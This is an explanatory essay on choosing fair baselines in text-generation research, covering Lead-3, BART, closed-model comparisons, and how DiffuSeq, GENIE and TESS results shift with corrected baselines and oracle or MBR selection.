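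The rule does badly on XSum, where it copies only one sentence because the references are one sentence long. (The BART paper labels this result Lead-3 too, but it matches the score that Narayan and colleagues got from the first sentence alone.) Narayan and colleagues also tried a program that uses the reference to pick the highest-scoring sentence in the article. It reached only 29.79, about the same as the pointer-generator network. That 2017 system therefore looks like a success on XSum and a failure on the other dataset.

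The rule also helps readers judge the size of an improvement. On CNN/DailyMail, BART is 3.7 points ahead of three copied sentences, so a one-point gain is more than a quarter of that lead. On XSum, BART is 29 points ahead, so the same gain is a much smaller share of the lead.

A trivial rule can reveal a faulty test. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. One of the tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, tried a scorer that only adds up how common the words in a sentence are and ignores their order. It got 66.3%, slightly more than the 66.1% of their best LSTM, an older kind of neural network.

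This result was suspiciously good. In 22 of BLiMP's 67 subtasks, the two sentences in each pair contain the same words in a different order, so the word counter gave them equal scores. The evaluation program counted ties as correct, which gave the word counter 100% on those subtasks. On the other 45 it averaged 49.8%, about what guessing would give. Păpușoi and Nisioi then built a dummy model that gives both sentences of every pair the same score, and the 2025 version of the program gave it 100%. Researchers who tested only neural models would probably have missed the fault, because such models rarely produce exact ties. BLiMP tests grammar rather than writing, but Franca and Tong's untrained programs also exposed a fault in generative perplexity.

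### BART

For several years, researchers usually chose BART as the standard model for comparison. Its developers pretrained it to repair damaged text. A program shuffled the sentences and replaced some passages with blanks, which might turn "The council met on Monday. It approved the new budget." into "It approved BLANK. The council BLANK Monday." BART had to write out the original. A blank could stand for several tokens or none, so the model also had to predict how much was missing. For the full-sized version, the program blanked out 30% of the tokens and shuffled all the sentences.

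The encoder reads the whole damaged text at once, so BART can use the words on both sides of a blank. To fine-tune BART for summarisation, a developer gives the encoder an article and trains the decoder to write the reference summary, without changing the model's design. Lewis and colleagues point out that summarising is closely related to repairing damaged text, since in both tasks the model copies information from its input but changes the form.

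BART beat the best earlier system in its paper's comparison by 0.8 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 6.3 on XSum. Its developers also released the weights, and with 406 million parameters it is small enough to fine-tune on modest hardware. Versions already fine-tuned on either dataset are free to download. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), for example, used downloaded versions of BART for both datasets but had to fine-tune T5 because it found no reliable public version.

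BART also performed well against its contemporaries. Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice*, fine-tuned BART, T5 and Google's PEGASUS on six datasets, from news to government reports. BART's average ROUGE-2 was 17.3, compared with 15.9 for PEGASUS and 14.3 for T5. Three of the researchers then rated summaries of 60 documents and preferred BART's. They found repetition in 1% of BART's summaries, 19% of PEGASUS's and 44% of T5's. The raters compared each summary with a human-written one and did not read the document, so their ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

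### Was it the repair task?

BART's lead over earlier systems could also have come from its size, data or training time. Lewis and colleagues therefore trained a set of smaller models of comparable size, each for a million steps on books and Wikipedia, and varied the pretraining task. They adjusted the learning rate and one detail of the architecture separately for each task, so that none suffered from settings that suited another. The table shows some of the results. The first column is a score for answering questions about a passage (higher is better), and the others are perplexities (lower is better):

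| Pretraining task | Questions (SQuAD) | Long answers (ELI5) | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token, as in GPT | 76.7 | 21.40 | 7.00 | 6.56 |
| Fill in single masked tokens, as in BERT | 90.0 | 24.77 | 7.87 | 7.06 |
| Restore a passage covering half the text | 87.0 | 23.40 | 6.80 | 6.19 |
| Fill in blanks of unknown length | 90.8 | 24.26 | 6.61 | 5.83 |
| Put shuffled sentences in order | 85.4 | 41.87 | 10.93 | 7.89 |
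| Blanks and shuffling, as in BART | 90.8 | 24.17 | 6.62 | 5.41 |

No pretraining task is best on every benchmark. Plain next-token prediction does worst on SQuAD and best on ELI5, where models write long answers to open questions. Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART is less effective when the input only loosely determines the output. If so, BART is a strong baseline for summaries, but a plain autoregressive model would be harder to beat for stories.

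A reimplemented baseline can also be weaker than the original. Lewis and colleagues reimplemented XLNet's pretraining task, and their version did worse than XLNet itself, which they attribute partly to leaving out XLNet's other improvements. The simplified version is the fairer baseline for judging the pretraining task, but finding out whether BART is better than XLNet requires the original XLNet.

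### Removing the new part

An ablation is the usual test of a new component, but it can be hard to decide how much to remove. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, asked why pretraining helps summarisers. The popular explanation was that models learn about language and the world from real text. The researchers took a small version of T5 and fine-tuned it from different starting points, using 10,000 training examples from each dataset. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

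| Starting point | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pretrained weights | 39.38 | 29.18 |
| Short pretraining on Wikipedia | 32.04 | 23.37 |
| Short pretraining on nonsense | 35.78 | 21.49 |
| Random weights | 9.86 | 15.49 |

The nonsense consisted of random sequences of three-letter strings such as "aaa" and "baa". The model's tasks included putting shuffled nonsense sentences back in order.

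Comparing only the first and last rows, pretraining seems to add 30 points on CNN/DailyMail. Pretraining on nonsense provides 88% of that gain, so most of it doesn't depend on knowledge learned from the text. On XSum, nonsense provides 44% of the gain, so knowledge may explain more of it there. Removing pretraining altogether removes several things at once, and the nonsense baseline helps separate some of their effects.

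The model with random weights is also an unusually weak baseline. A pointer-generator network, which had no pretraining either, scored 29.68 on the same CNN/DailyMail examples. Much of the 30-point gap therefore reflects how badly T5 learns from 10,000 examples without pretraining. None of the versions in the table reaches the 40.42 that Lewis and colleagues report for copying three sentences.

### Human writers

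Many papers treat the dataset's references as the human level, which is risky now that raters often prefer a system's summaries. This already happened with a version of BART that Demeter and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of all six datasets. For 18 of the 60 documents, at least two of the three raters scored its summary higher than the human one for useful information. On CNN/DailyMail, they did so for 8 of 10 documents. The raters knew which summary was human, which may have influenced their scores in either direction.

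A fairer human baseline comes from people who, like the freelancers Zhang and colleagues hired, write for the same readers and follow the same instructions as the system. The evaluation then has to use readers' judgments rather than ROUGE scores to compare their writing with the system's.

### What has replaced BART?

For most uses, the obvious baseline for a new text-generation system is now a prompted model that follows instructions. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann, 2023) describes fine-tuning T5 or BART as the standard way to build a summariser until about 2022. Much larger autoregressive models could then summarise when prompted, and readers preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of a leading fine-tuned system.

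On XSum, Maynez and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, one example in its prompt, and it scored 28.6 on ROUGE-L. A fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 36.5, the same as PaLM after fine-tuning. They conclude that small encoder-decoder models remain strong baselines among fine-tuned systems, but that overlap scores such as ROUGE-L are not enough to compare prompted with fine-tuned systems, which requires human raters.

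Maynez and colleagues also advise against writing a special prompt for each model, since a prompt that suits one model gives that model an advantage. But ACL Rolling Review lists baselines with poorly tuned prompts as a common flaw. Developers can address both concerns by spending the same effort on every system's prompt.

Researchers still use BART in 2026, usually next to newer models. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tested a way of training summarisers to make fewer factual errors. Before applying it, they measured how well the articles supported each model's XSum summaries, using an automatic score called AlignScore (higher is better):

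| Model | Parameters | Beam search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 406 million | 61.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 59.7 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 3 billion | 86.1 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 7 billion | 82.5 | 60.2 |

LLaMA's 24-point lead over BART reflects differences in training as well as size. BART and GPT-J had been fine-tuned on XSum's often unfaithful references, while LLaMA and DeepSeek were prompted. On a collection of Reddit posts, LLaMA's lead over BART was only 6.5 points. The last column shows how easily a poor choice of decoding method can weaken a baseline. With random sampling, BART scores less than a third as high as with beam search, and almost any system could beat it.

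*BLooP* (2026), which presents a decoding method for summaries, compares fine-tuned versions of BART, PEGASUS and T5 with instruction-following models. For languages other than English, researchers often use multilingual relatives of BART. *Cross Lingual Abstractive Summarization for Marathi* (2026), on summarising Marathi texts in English, uses two of them as baselines: IndicBART, with a ROUGE-1 of 36.6, and mBART-50, with 60.5. A new system that scored 50 would beat IndicBART by more than 13 points but lose to mBART-50 by more than 10, so whether it is "better than a BART baseline" depends on which model is used.

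BART is still the right baseline for a new system of similar size that is fine-tuned for one task and publicly downloadable. Researchers have tested some diffusion summarisers against it for this reason. However, beating BART is no longer evidence that a system writes the best summaries available.

### Can reviewers insist on a closed model?

Many of the strongest systems are closed, meaning that a company runs them on its own servers and reveals little about them. Researchers have disagreed since ChatGPT appeared about whether papers have to include such systems as baselines. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) proposes this rule: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

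Rogers argues that comparing a new design with GPT-4 produces a result that can't be interpreted. GPT-4 might already use the same idea. Differences in size, training data or settings, which OpenAI has not disclosed, could explain why the new design wins or loses. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 on the test articles, and it can change the model between the experiment and its publication. Rogers considers a closed model's score at most an "upper bound or existence proof", which shows what some unknown mixture of methods and data can achieve.

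Closed models can also disappear. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex, a closed OpenAI model, when the company announced on a Monday that it would end support by Thursday, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds that users of a closed model usually can't separate it from the hidden prompts, filters and search tools around it. It cites a prime-number recognition test on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023.

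Readers want to know what is possible now, and a paper that leaves out the best systems can mislead them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. The models tested trailed the best one available at the time by a median of 10.45 points on an index of model capability, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag grew by about 4 points a year. Yet roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

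The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests. Among 746 that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also don't know whether newer models would have changed any paper's result, and they studied tests of existing models, not presentations of new ones. But papers presenting new models can mislead readers in a similar way. If a paper reports that a new summariser beats BART and T5 and calls it "state of the art", a newspaper editor may well conclude that it is better than the chatbot the newsroom already pays for.

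The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different claims in mind. A comparison with a closed model gives almost no evidence about whether a new design is a good idea, but it can give a lot about whether anyone should use the system. When a closed model clearly does a task better, Rogers advises researchers to drop the words "state of the art" and claim an improvement over the best open system. ACL Rolling Review has adopted a similar rule that reviewers should request a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claim.

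Open instruction-trained models such as Llama now offer a middle option, since a researcher can keep a fixed copy and run it without hidden additions. Michaelov and colleagues consider downloadable weights sufficient for comparing models. Rogers also requires documented training data and enough information to rebuild the model, a standard Llama would not meet. This stricter standard matters most for contamination, because the weights alone don't reveal whether a model was trained on the test articles.

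### Baselines for a small summariser

Suppose a team has built Cedar, a hypothetical summariser with 400 million parameters. It resembles BART but has a new component, the planner, which lists the facts to include before the decoder starts writing. The team has fine-tuned Cedar on CNN/DailyMail and will publish the weights. It wants to claim that Cedar is the best summariser of its size, that the planner is the reason, and that newspapers should run Cedar on their own computers. These baselines would test the claims:

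| Baseline | How to run it | Bad news for Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | Copy three sentences | Readers like the copied sentences as much |
| BART-large | Fine-tune it with as many trial settings as Cedar got, and use beam search | BART does as well |
| Cedar without the planner | Retrain it, with larger layers to make up for the lost parameters | The score barely drops |
| Cedar with a scrambled planner | Retrain it with random facts from the article in the plan | The score barely drops |
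| An open instruction-following model with about 3 billion parameters | Prompt it, with some effort spent on the prompt | Readers prefer it, and it runs on the same computers |
| A leading closed model | Use new articles, and record the version and date | Readers prefer it by a margin worth paying for |
| Freelance writers | Pay for summaries of 100 articles | Readers prefer them by a wide margin |

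The team could start by running the public version of BART, which should score about 44 ROUGE-1 points. If it scores 41, something is wrong with the team's scoring program or decoding settings, and it is better to find out before comparing anything with Cedar.

The scrambled planner corresponds to the nonsense text in the study by Krishna and colleagues. If Cedar does equally well with random facts in its plan, the planner may help only by giving the decoder more text to work with, and the team should not credit planning. ROUGE is adequate for a first look at the two reduced versions of Cedar, which learn from the same references. The team needs readers to judge the summaries by the prompted models and the freelancers. The freelancers would cost $400 at the $4 per summary that Zhang and colleagues paid.

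The team can leave out PEGASUS and T5 if computing time is short, since both did worse than BART in the comparison by Demeter and colleagues. GPT-J is 15 times as large as BART and was no more faithful on XSum, so it would add little. The closed model is necessary only because of the advice to newspapers. If the team drops that advice and claims only that planning improves small summarisers, Lead-3, BART and the two reduced versions of Cedar are enough.

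## What becomes of a claim when an obvious comparison is missing?

Leaving a competing model out of a results table can change what the other numbers mean, even though they remain correct. If Cedar's developers compared it only with Lead-3 and a pointer-generator network, they could truthfully report a clear win, even if BART did better than all three. Something similar happened in 2022 with DiffuSeq, one of the first diffusion models to write text in response to other text.

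### DiffuSeq and its six baselines

*DiffuSeq* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2022) joins the input and output into one sequence of embeddings. Training adds random noise only to the output's embeddings, and a network learns to restore the originals. To generate text, the model starts with pure noise in place of the output and removes the noise over 2,000 steps, rounding the embeddings to the nearest words as it goes.

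The model had no pretraining. It learned each task from that task's own examples, such as 147,000 pairs of questions with the same meaning from the website Quora (for paraphrasing) and 119,000 passages with matching questions (for question generation). The other two tasks were simplifying sentences and replying in a conversation. Gong and colleagues report "comparable or even better performance than six established baselines", including pretrained ones. These are the BLEU scores for three of the tasks, with model sizes in millions of parameters:

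| System | Size | Pretrained? | Paraphrasing | Question generation | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (an older recurrent network) | 65 | No | 18.9 | 6.5 | 32.6 |
| Plain Transformer, in the preprint | 80 | No | 5.8 | 3.6 | 24.5 |
| Plain Transformer, in the final version | 80 | No | 27.2 | 16.6 | 26.9 |
| LevT | 80 | No | 22.7 | 9.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-2 base | 117 | Yes | 19.8 | 7.4 | 30.8 |
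| GPT-2 large | 774 | Yes | 20.6 | 11.1 | 26.9 |
| GPVAE-T5 | 220 | Yes | 24.1 | 12.5 | 33.9 |
| DiffuSeq | 91 | No | 24.1 | 17.3 | 36.2 |

The comparison includes a plain Transformer, LevT and GPVAE-T5. The Transformer is the network design behind BART, GPT-2 and T5, but this one was trained only on the task's examples. LevT writes by repeatedly inserting and deleting tokens, and GPVAE-T5 is a version of T5 modified to give more varied output. The comparison omits ordinary T5 and BART, although BART had been public for three years and was a standard choice for turning one text into another.

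### A baseline that scored too low

The table has two rows for the plain Transformer because its scores changed between versions of the paper. In the October 2022 preprint, the Transformer scored 5.8 on paraphrasing, less than a third of the older GRU's score. Gong and colleagues compared DiffuSeq with these two baselines on four tasks, using three quality scores for each, and reported that DiffuSeq won 23 of the 24 comparisons.

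The final version of the DiffuSeq paper credits a colleague, Chenxin An, with updating the Transformer's results. The Transformer's paraphrasing score is almost five times as high as in the earlier version, and the paper does not explain what went wrong the first time. In the corrected table, DiffuSeq wins 20 of the 24 comparisons. The new text drops the earlier count of wins and makes a much weaker claim, that DiffuSeq beats each baseline on at least one quality score in every task.

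Comparison with the corrected Transformer is the best test of DiffuSeq's design, because the two models are similar in size, were trained on the same examples and had no pretraining. The Transformer is 3.1 points ahead on paraphrasing, 0.7 behind on question generation and 9.3 behind on simplification. The simplification gap may overstate DiffuSeq's advantage. The Transformer still scores well below the GRU on that task, so something may be wrong with that run as well.

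GPT-2 large also did surprisingly badly on paraphrasing, scoring 6.6 points lower than the plain Transformer even though it is nearly ten times as large and was pretrained. Decoding could be part of the reason. In *Latent Diffusion for Language Generation*, Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base, the smaller version of BART, on the Quora questions. It got a ROUGE-1 of 61.9 with beam search but only 51.5 when it drew tokens at random from the most likely ones. Gong and colleagues list random sampling as GPT-2's source of variety. If they computed its quality scores from the same outputs, the sampling probably made GPT-2 look worse than it was.

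### Choosing among ten attempts

DiffuSeq's quality scores do not describe single outputs. For each input, the model wrote ten candidates, and a program picked one by a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR. The program compares the candidates with each other and keeps the one that resembles the rest most closely. With a set S of candidates and BLEU as the measure of resemblance, the choice is

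$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in S} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y' \in S}\text{BLEU}(y, y')$$

Three of DiffuSeq's paraphrases of "How do I make friends" can serve as an example:

- A: "How can I make friends?"
- B: "How can I make friends better?"
- C: "What is the best way to make friends?"

We can use the F1 score for shared words instead of BLEU to keep the arithmetic short. The score is 0.91 for A and B, 0.31 for A and C, and 0.29 for B and C. The averages are 0.61 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.30 for C, so the program picks A. The program tends to discard odd candidates, including those with mistakes.

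MBR needs no reference, so anyone who uses the model can apply it, though it takes ten runs instead of one. Other systems can use it too, but the paper doesn't mention using it for the baselines in its main table. In a separate test, Gong and colleagues did apply it to GPT-2. DiffuSeq scored below GPT-2 with one or three candidates and above it with more. GPT-2's candidates were so similar that choosing among them gained little. This result supports their argument that variety can be turned into quality, but it also means that DiffuSeq's lead over GPT-2 depended on the selection.

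A later paper quotes another team's tests of DiffuSeq without selection. In those tests, it scores 18.5 rather than 24.1 on paraphrasing, 15.8 rather than 17.3 on question generation, and 29.9 rather than 36.2 on simplification. DiffuSeq therefore falls below even the smaller GPT-2 on paraphrasing and simplification, and only its question generation result holds up well.

Selection also affects the paper's claim about variety. Gong and colleagues measured quality on one text chosen from ten, but variety on three unselected samples per input. The table reports both results in one row, although no way of running the model achieves both, because selection leaves the user with a single paraphrase and three unselected paraphrases are of lower quality.

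### What BART's scores changed

Karimi Mahabadi, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BART on the same tasks in *TESS*, the later paper, which was about another diffusion model. BART reached a BLEU of 30.4 on paraphrasing and 17.4 on question generation. The best earlier autoregressive system in their table, GPVAE-T5, scored 24.1 and 12.5, so BART seems to raise the autoregressive baseline by 6.3 and 4.9 points.

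These gains are too large, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues left out the plain Transformer when they copied results from the DiffuSeq paper. BART is only 3.2 and 0.8 points ahead of the corrected Transformer. DiffuSeq's standing therefore depends heavily on which rows a reader has seen:

| DiffuSeq compared with the best other system in | Paraphrasing | Question generation |
|---|---|---|
| The preprint | 0.0 | +4.8 |
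| The final version, with the corrected Transformer | −3.1 | +0.7 |
| The final version plus BART | −6.3 | −0.1 |
| The same, with DiffuSeq's unselected outputs | −11.9 | −1.6 |

(TESS itself is not included.) On paraphrasing, a tie for first place becomes a deficit of almost 12 points. On question generation, correcting the Transformer baseline matters much more than adding the missing BART row.

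The last two rows are less exact than they look, because the two teams computed BLEU differently. Gong and colleagues scored each sentence separately, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used SacreBLEU, which normally pools the matches from the whole test set. Suppose 4 of 4 word pairs in one output match the reference, and 4 of 16 match in another. Scoring the outputs separately gives 1 and 0.25, which average 0.63, but pooling them gives 8/20, or 0.40. The two methods usually differ by less than this, but a gap of 0.1 BLEU points between scores from two programs is still too small to show that either model is better.

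The large gap on paraphrasing probably reflects a real difference, since Lovelace and colleagues tested BART-base separately and also found it ahead. On the Quora questions, BART-base had a ROUGE-L of 59.5. DiffuSeq scored 52.7 without selection but came close to BART-base with it, at 58.8.

BART's advantage shows that someone who needed paraphrases in 2022 should have used BART. It is weak evidence about diffusion as a design, because BART was pretrained on 160 gigabytes of text.

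### Did TESS match BART?

TESS came close to BART on nearly everything. It scored 30.2 on paraphrasing, compared with BART's 30.4, and 19.5 on question generation, compared with BART's 17.4. On CNN/DailyMail, its ROUGE-1 was 42.3 and BART's was 42.9. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave BART the same tuning budget as their other rerun baseline. They did not use MBR, so these scores are for single outputs.

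The TESS researchers, however, started from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT already pretrained to fill in masked words, and trained it further as a diffusion model. This makes the comparison with BART fairer but the one with DiffuSeq less fair. To see how much pretraining mattered, they also trained TESS from random weights on question generation. Its BLEU hardly fell, from 19.5 to 19.0, but its BERTScore dropped from 65.8 to 60.8, below GPT-2 large. Whether pretraining explains TESS's success therefore depends on the metric.

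TESS also needed far more computation than BART to generate text. Its main results use 1,000 steps, and at that setting it runs at about a ninth of BART's speed, according to a later paper. With 100 steps, its ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail was 39.6 instead of 39.7, so most of the steps were unnecessary. With 10 steps, it fell to 35.6.

The BART baseline needs checking too. BART's developers had published a ROUGE-1 of 44.16 on CNN/DailyMail, 1.3 points more than the 42.9 in the TESS paper. The main reason is probably that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used base-sized models, while the published score belongs to the full-sized BART. They also list a limit of 392 tokens for the articles, which covers about half of an average CNN article. BART can read much longer inputs, so the limit may have removed an advantage and lowered its score.

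Base-sized models with the same input are a sensible comparison for testing the method, but TESS would have to score above 44.16 to support a claim that it is the best summariser, and it scores almost 2 points below that.

### What DiffuSeq's results still support

DiffuSeq did show that a diffusion model can learn to rewrite short texts from a modest number of examples. If it may choose among ten attempts, it does about as well overall as a plain Transformer of similar size. Its attempts also differ more from each other on most tasks. In three paraphrases of the same question, 86% of its four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 73% for the Transformer and 50% for GPT-2 large. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 61% for BART on a similar measure. (GPT-2 base was more varied than DiffuSeq on question generation, at 92% to 81%, but its questions scored much worse.)

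The results no longer support the claim that DiffuSeq performs as well as strong pretrained systems. GPT-2 and GPVAE-T5 were the only pretrained models in the table, and an 80-million-parameter Transformer without pretraining beats both on two of the three tasks above, so they were weaker baselines than their size and reputation suggested.

The results do not extend to longer texts either. Lovelace and colleagues used the DiffuSeq developers' own code to train the model on XSum. DiffuSeq scored 18.9 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.9 for BART-base, and they describe its summaries as incoherent. Copying the first sentence of the article scores 16.3 on the same dataset.

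### GENIE, and selection with the answer in hand

A table that includes BART can still mislead if it compares systems under different rules. *Text Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2022) presented GENIE, a diffusion model pretrained for 50 days on eight GPUs with 160 gigabytes of text, as much as BART had. GENIE beat BART-base by a wide margin, with ROUGE-1 scores of 45.6 to 41.3 on CNN/DailyMail and 42.9 to 39.8 on XSum.

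GENIE generated ten summaries of each article, and Lin and colleagues kept the one with "the highest score". They explain in their appendix that drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will be close to the reference. Lovelace and colleagues call this oracle selection because it requires the reference. In the example about making friends, suppose the reference had been "What is a good way to make friends?" MBR would still pick A, because it doesn't use the reference. Oracle selection would pick C, whose F1 score with the reference is 0.75, compared with 0.31 for A. Nobody can select summaries this way in practice, because anyone who had the reference would not need the summary.

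Lovelace and colleagues show how much the method of selection matters. In their own system, a diffusion model produces a compressed representation of the summary, and BART-base's decoder turns it into words. They report its scores separately for each way of choosing. These are ROUGE-1 scores on XSum:

| System | One sample | MBR, five samples | Oracle, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuSeq | 18.9 | 19.3 | 23.5 |
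| GENIE | – | – | 41.2 |
| Diffusion with BART-base's decoder | 37.6 | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| BART-base with beam search | 39.9 | – | – |

Their system scores below BART-base with a single sample or with MBR, but 2.5 points above it with the oracle. MBR adds only 0.6 points to the single-sample score, while the oracle adds 4.8. If they had reported only the oracle scores next to BART's, they could have claimed to beat BART without a false number in the table. They instead present the oracle scores as an upper bound, which shows that good summaries are often among the five samples but that MBR fails to select them.

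Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reran GENIE with its published weights and the same decoding settings as TESS. GENIE's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 45.6 to 41.8. This put it 1.1 points behind BART, after a 4.3-point lead in its own paper.

Its ROUGE-L fell twice as far, from 43.1 to 35.5. The teams may have used different versions of ROUGE-L, which would explain some of this drop. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues name their software package but not which of its ROUGE-L versions they used. The ROUGE-1 results are therefore safer to rely on.

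Lin and colleagues also ran a fairer test, though it gets less attention in their paper. They asked a judge model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to rate ten summaries per article from each system on a scale from 1 to 3, with no selection. BART scored 2.96 on CNN/DailyMail and 2.69 on XSum, while GENIE scored 2.90 and 2.58. GENIE's summaries were also far more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 38 to BART's 84 on CNN/DailyMail, even though BART used a form of beam search designed for variety. Slightly worse but much more varied summaries are a believable and interesting result for an early diffusion model. The result is hard to see in the ROUGE table, where GENIE looks better at everything.

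### A summariser ten points behind BART

A paper can compare its system with BART, find that it performs clearly worse, and still have a result to report. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Model for Efficient Text Summarization*, Do, Do and colleagues (2024) worked on diffusion models that mask tokens instead of adding noise to embeddings. Three earlier models of this kind could write headlines but scored a ROUGE-1 of 0.0 on CNN/DailyMail. Do and colleagues suspected that random masking left these models without a sensible order for writing long texts. Their own system tends to mask the words most important to the meaning last in training, so it learns to write names and other key words first.

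The new model scored 32.8, a large advance for diffusion models but still 10 points behind BART, which scored 42.9. If the table had left out BART, a reader would see only a jump from 0 to almost 33 and might conclude that diffusion had solved summarisation. Do and colleagues admit in their limitations section that autoregressive models are still better.

Their table also omits Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of an article. Lead-3 scores 40.4 on this dataset, so the new model is well behind it too. The earlier models' scores of zero also look odd. A summary consisting only of the word "the" would usually score above zero, so these models must have produced practically no usable words. This could be due to a weakness in their design or a training failure that better settings would have fixed.

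The scores in the TESS row are also wrong. They were copied from the ones Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported for GENIE. A longer table in the appendix repeats this row and adds GENIE's original, oracle-selected scores. GENIE's results therefore appear there twice, with 41.8 under TESS's name and 45.6 under GENIE's, and TESS's actual score of 42.3 appears in neither table.

The paper's other main claim is speed. With ten steps, the new model writes about twice as fast as BART. A second version, which replaces the Transformer with a faster type of network called Mamba, is four times as fast but scores only 23.8. These gains are less impressive because both versions write much worse summaries than BART. A smaller BART would also be faster than BART, and copying three sentences takes almost no time. To show a useful gain in speed, Do and colleagues would need to show that their model is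 faster than an autoregressive model that scores about 33.

### Should a new idea have to beat a mature system?

Some researchers would object that this criticism is unfair to early work. Lin and colleagues write that diffusion models need not outperform autoregressive ones in every respect, and that the field needs new ideas. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues write that BART's pretraining suits these tasks especially well, while TESS had no pretraining as a diffusion model.

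There is a good argument against requiring every new design to beat the best existing system at once. In 2022, autoregressive models had years of refinement behind them, while DiffuSeq had 91 million parameters and no pretraining. Such a requirement would favour small changes to whatever already works. It would also have discouraged research on diffusion language models, which Google, NVIDIA and Inception now release.

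This argument excuses a lower score but doesn't justify leaving the stronger system out of the table. If DiffuSeq had included BART, it could have reported that a small diffusion model without pretraining falls 6 points short of BART on paraphrasing, roughly matches it on question generation and offers more varied outputs. That would have made a good case for more research and shown other researchers where the problem was.

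Limited compute is a weak reason to omit the BART baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained for 90,000 steps on the Quora questions, and BART ran at 1.4 steps per second on one graphics processor, so training it for that many steps would take about 18 hours. Gong and colleagues used four such processors to train DiffuSeq.

No table can include every system, and critics can always name another missing one, so the comparisons a paper needs depend on what it claims. If Gong and colleagues had claimed only that diffusion can compete with other designs trained from scratch, they would have needed the plain Transformer but not BART. But they claimed more, and said in their abstract that the baselines included a state-of-the-art model based on pretrained language models. Readers could reasonably take this to mean that DiffuSeq kept up with the best pretrained systems, so the table should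 have included BART, the most widely used one for such tasks.

Authors may also worry that reviewers will reject a paper whose table shows its model losing, which gives them an incentive to leave out strong rivals. Reviewers can reduce this incentive by judging a new design on what its authors claim for it instead of on its rank. Do and colleagues made that easy by claiming the best results among discrete diffusion models and putting BART's higher scores in the same table.

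## What has to be equal for a comparison of architectures to be fair?

DiffuSeq and the plain Transformer had similar numbers of parameters and the same training data, but DiffuSeq used far more computation to generate text. It ran its network 2,000 times for each of ten candidate texts, while a Transformer runs about once per token. Researchers can't remove every such difference, because making two designs equal in one resource often makes them unequal in another.

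### What researchers can hold equal

Each choice tends to help some designs more than others:

| Held equal | Tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Designs that use each parameter more often, such as diffusion models with many steps |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | Designs that learn quickly from each token, such as autoregressive models |
| Unique training text | Designs that keep learning from repeated text, such as diffusion models |
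| Training operations | Designs that learn a lot from little arithmetic, such as autoregressive models |
| Memory | Designs whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text |
| Generation cost | Diffusion models with few steps and one user, autoregressive models with many users |
| Tokeniser | The design that the tokeniser suits |
| Tuning | The design that the shared recipe came from, or the one that researchers know best |
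| Decoding settings | The design that those settings suit |

A shared tokeniser makes perplexities comparable (without one, researchers can use bits per byte). The choice of tokeniser also affects how much text a model is trained on for a given number of tokens. If one tokeniser averages 4 bytes per token and another averages 3, then 100 billion tokens are 400 gigabytes of text for the first model and 300 for the second. For a model that processes single bytes, they are only 100 gigabytes.

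Memory limits matter most for long texts. A Transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token, while a linear model compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave three families of linear models states of the same size and divided their parameters in the same way, so that differences in their scores would mostly reflect how each family updates its state.

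Allen-Zhu's comparison of linear models with Transformers was less equal. At the two smaller sizes, for instance, the linear models trained on longer stretches of text and at three learning rates instead of two. These differences favoured the linear models, which were still worse at finding a fact in a short text. An unequal comparison can therefore be good evidence if the favoured models do worse.

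Equal decoding settings don't guarantee equal conditions either, which is why Pynadath and colleagues match models on entropy instead of temperature.

### Six operations per parameter and token

Researchers usually estimate the arithmetic needed for training with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The number of operations needed to train a model is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process a token, a model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 96 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 96 × 10⁹, or 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

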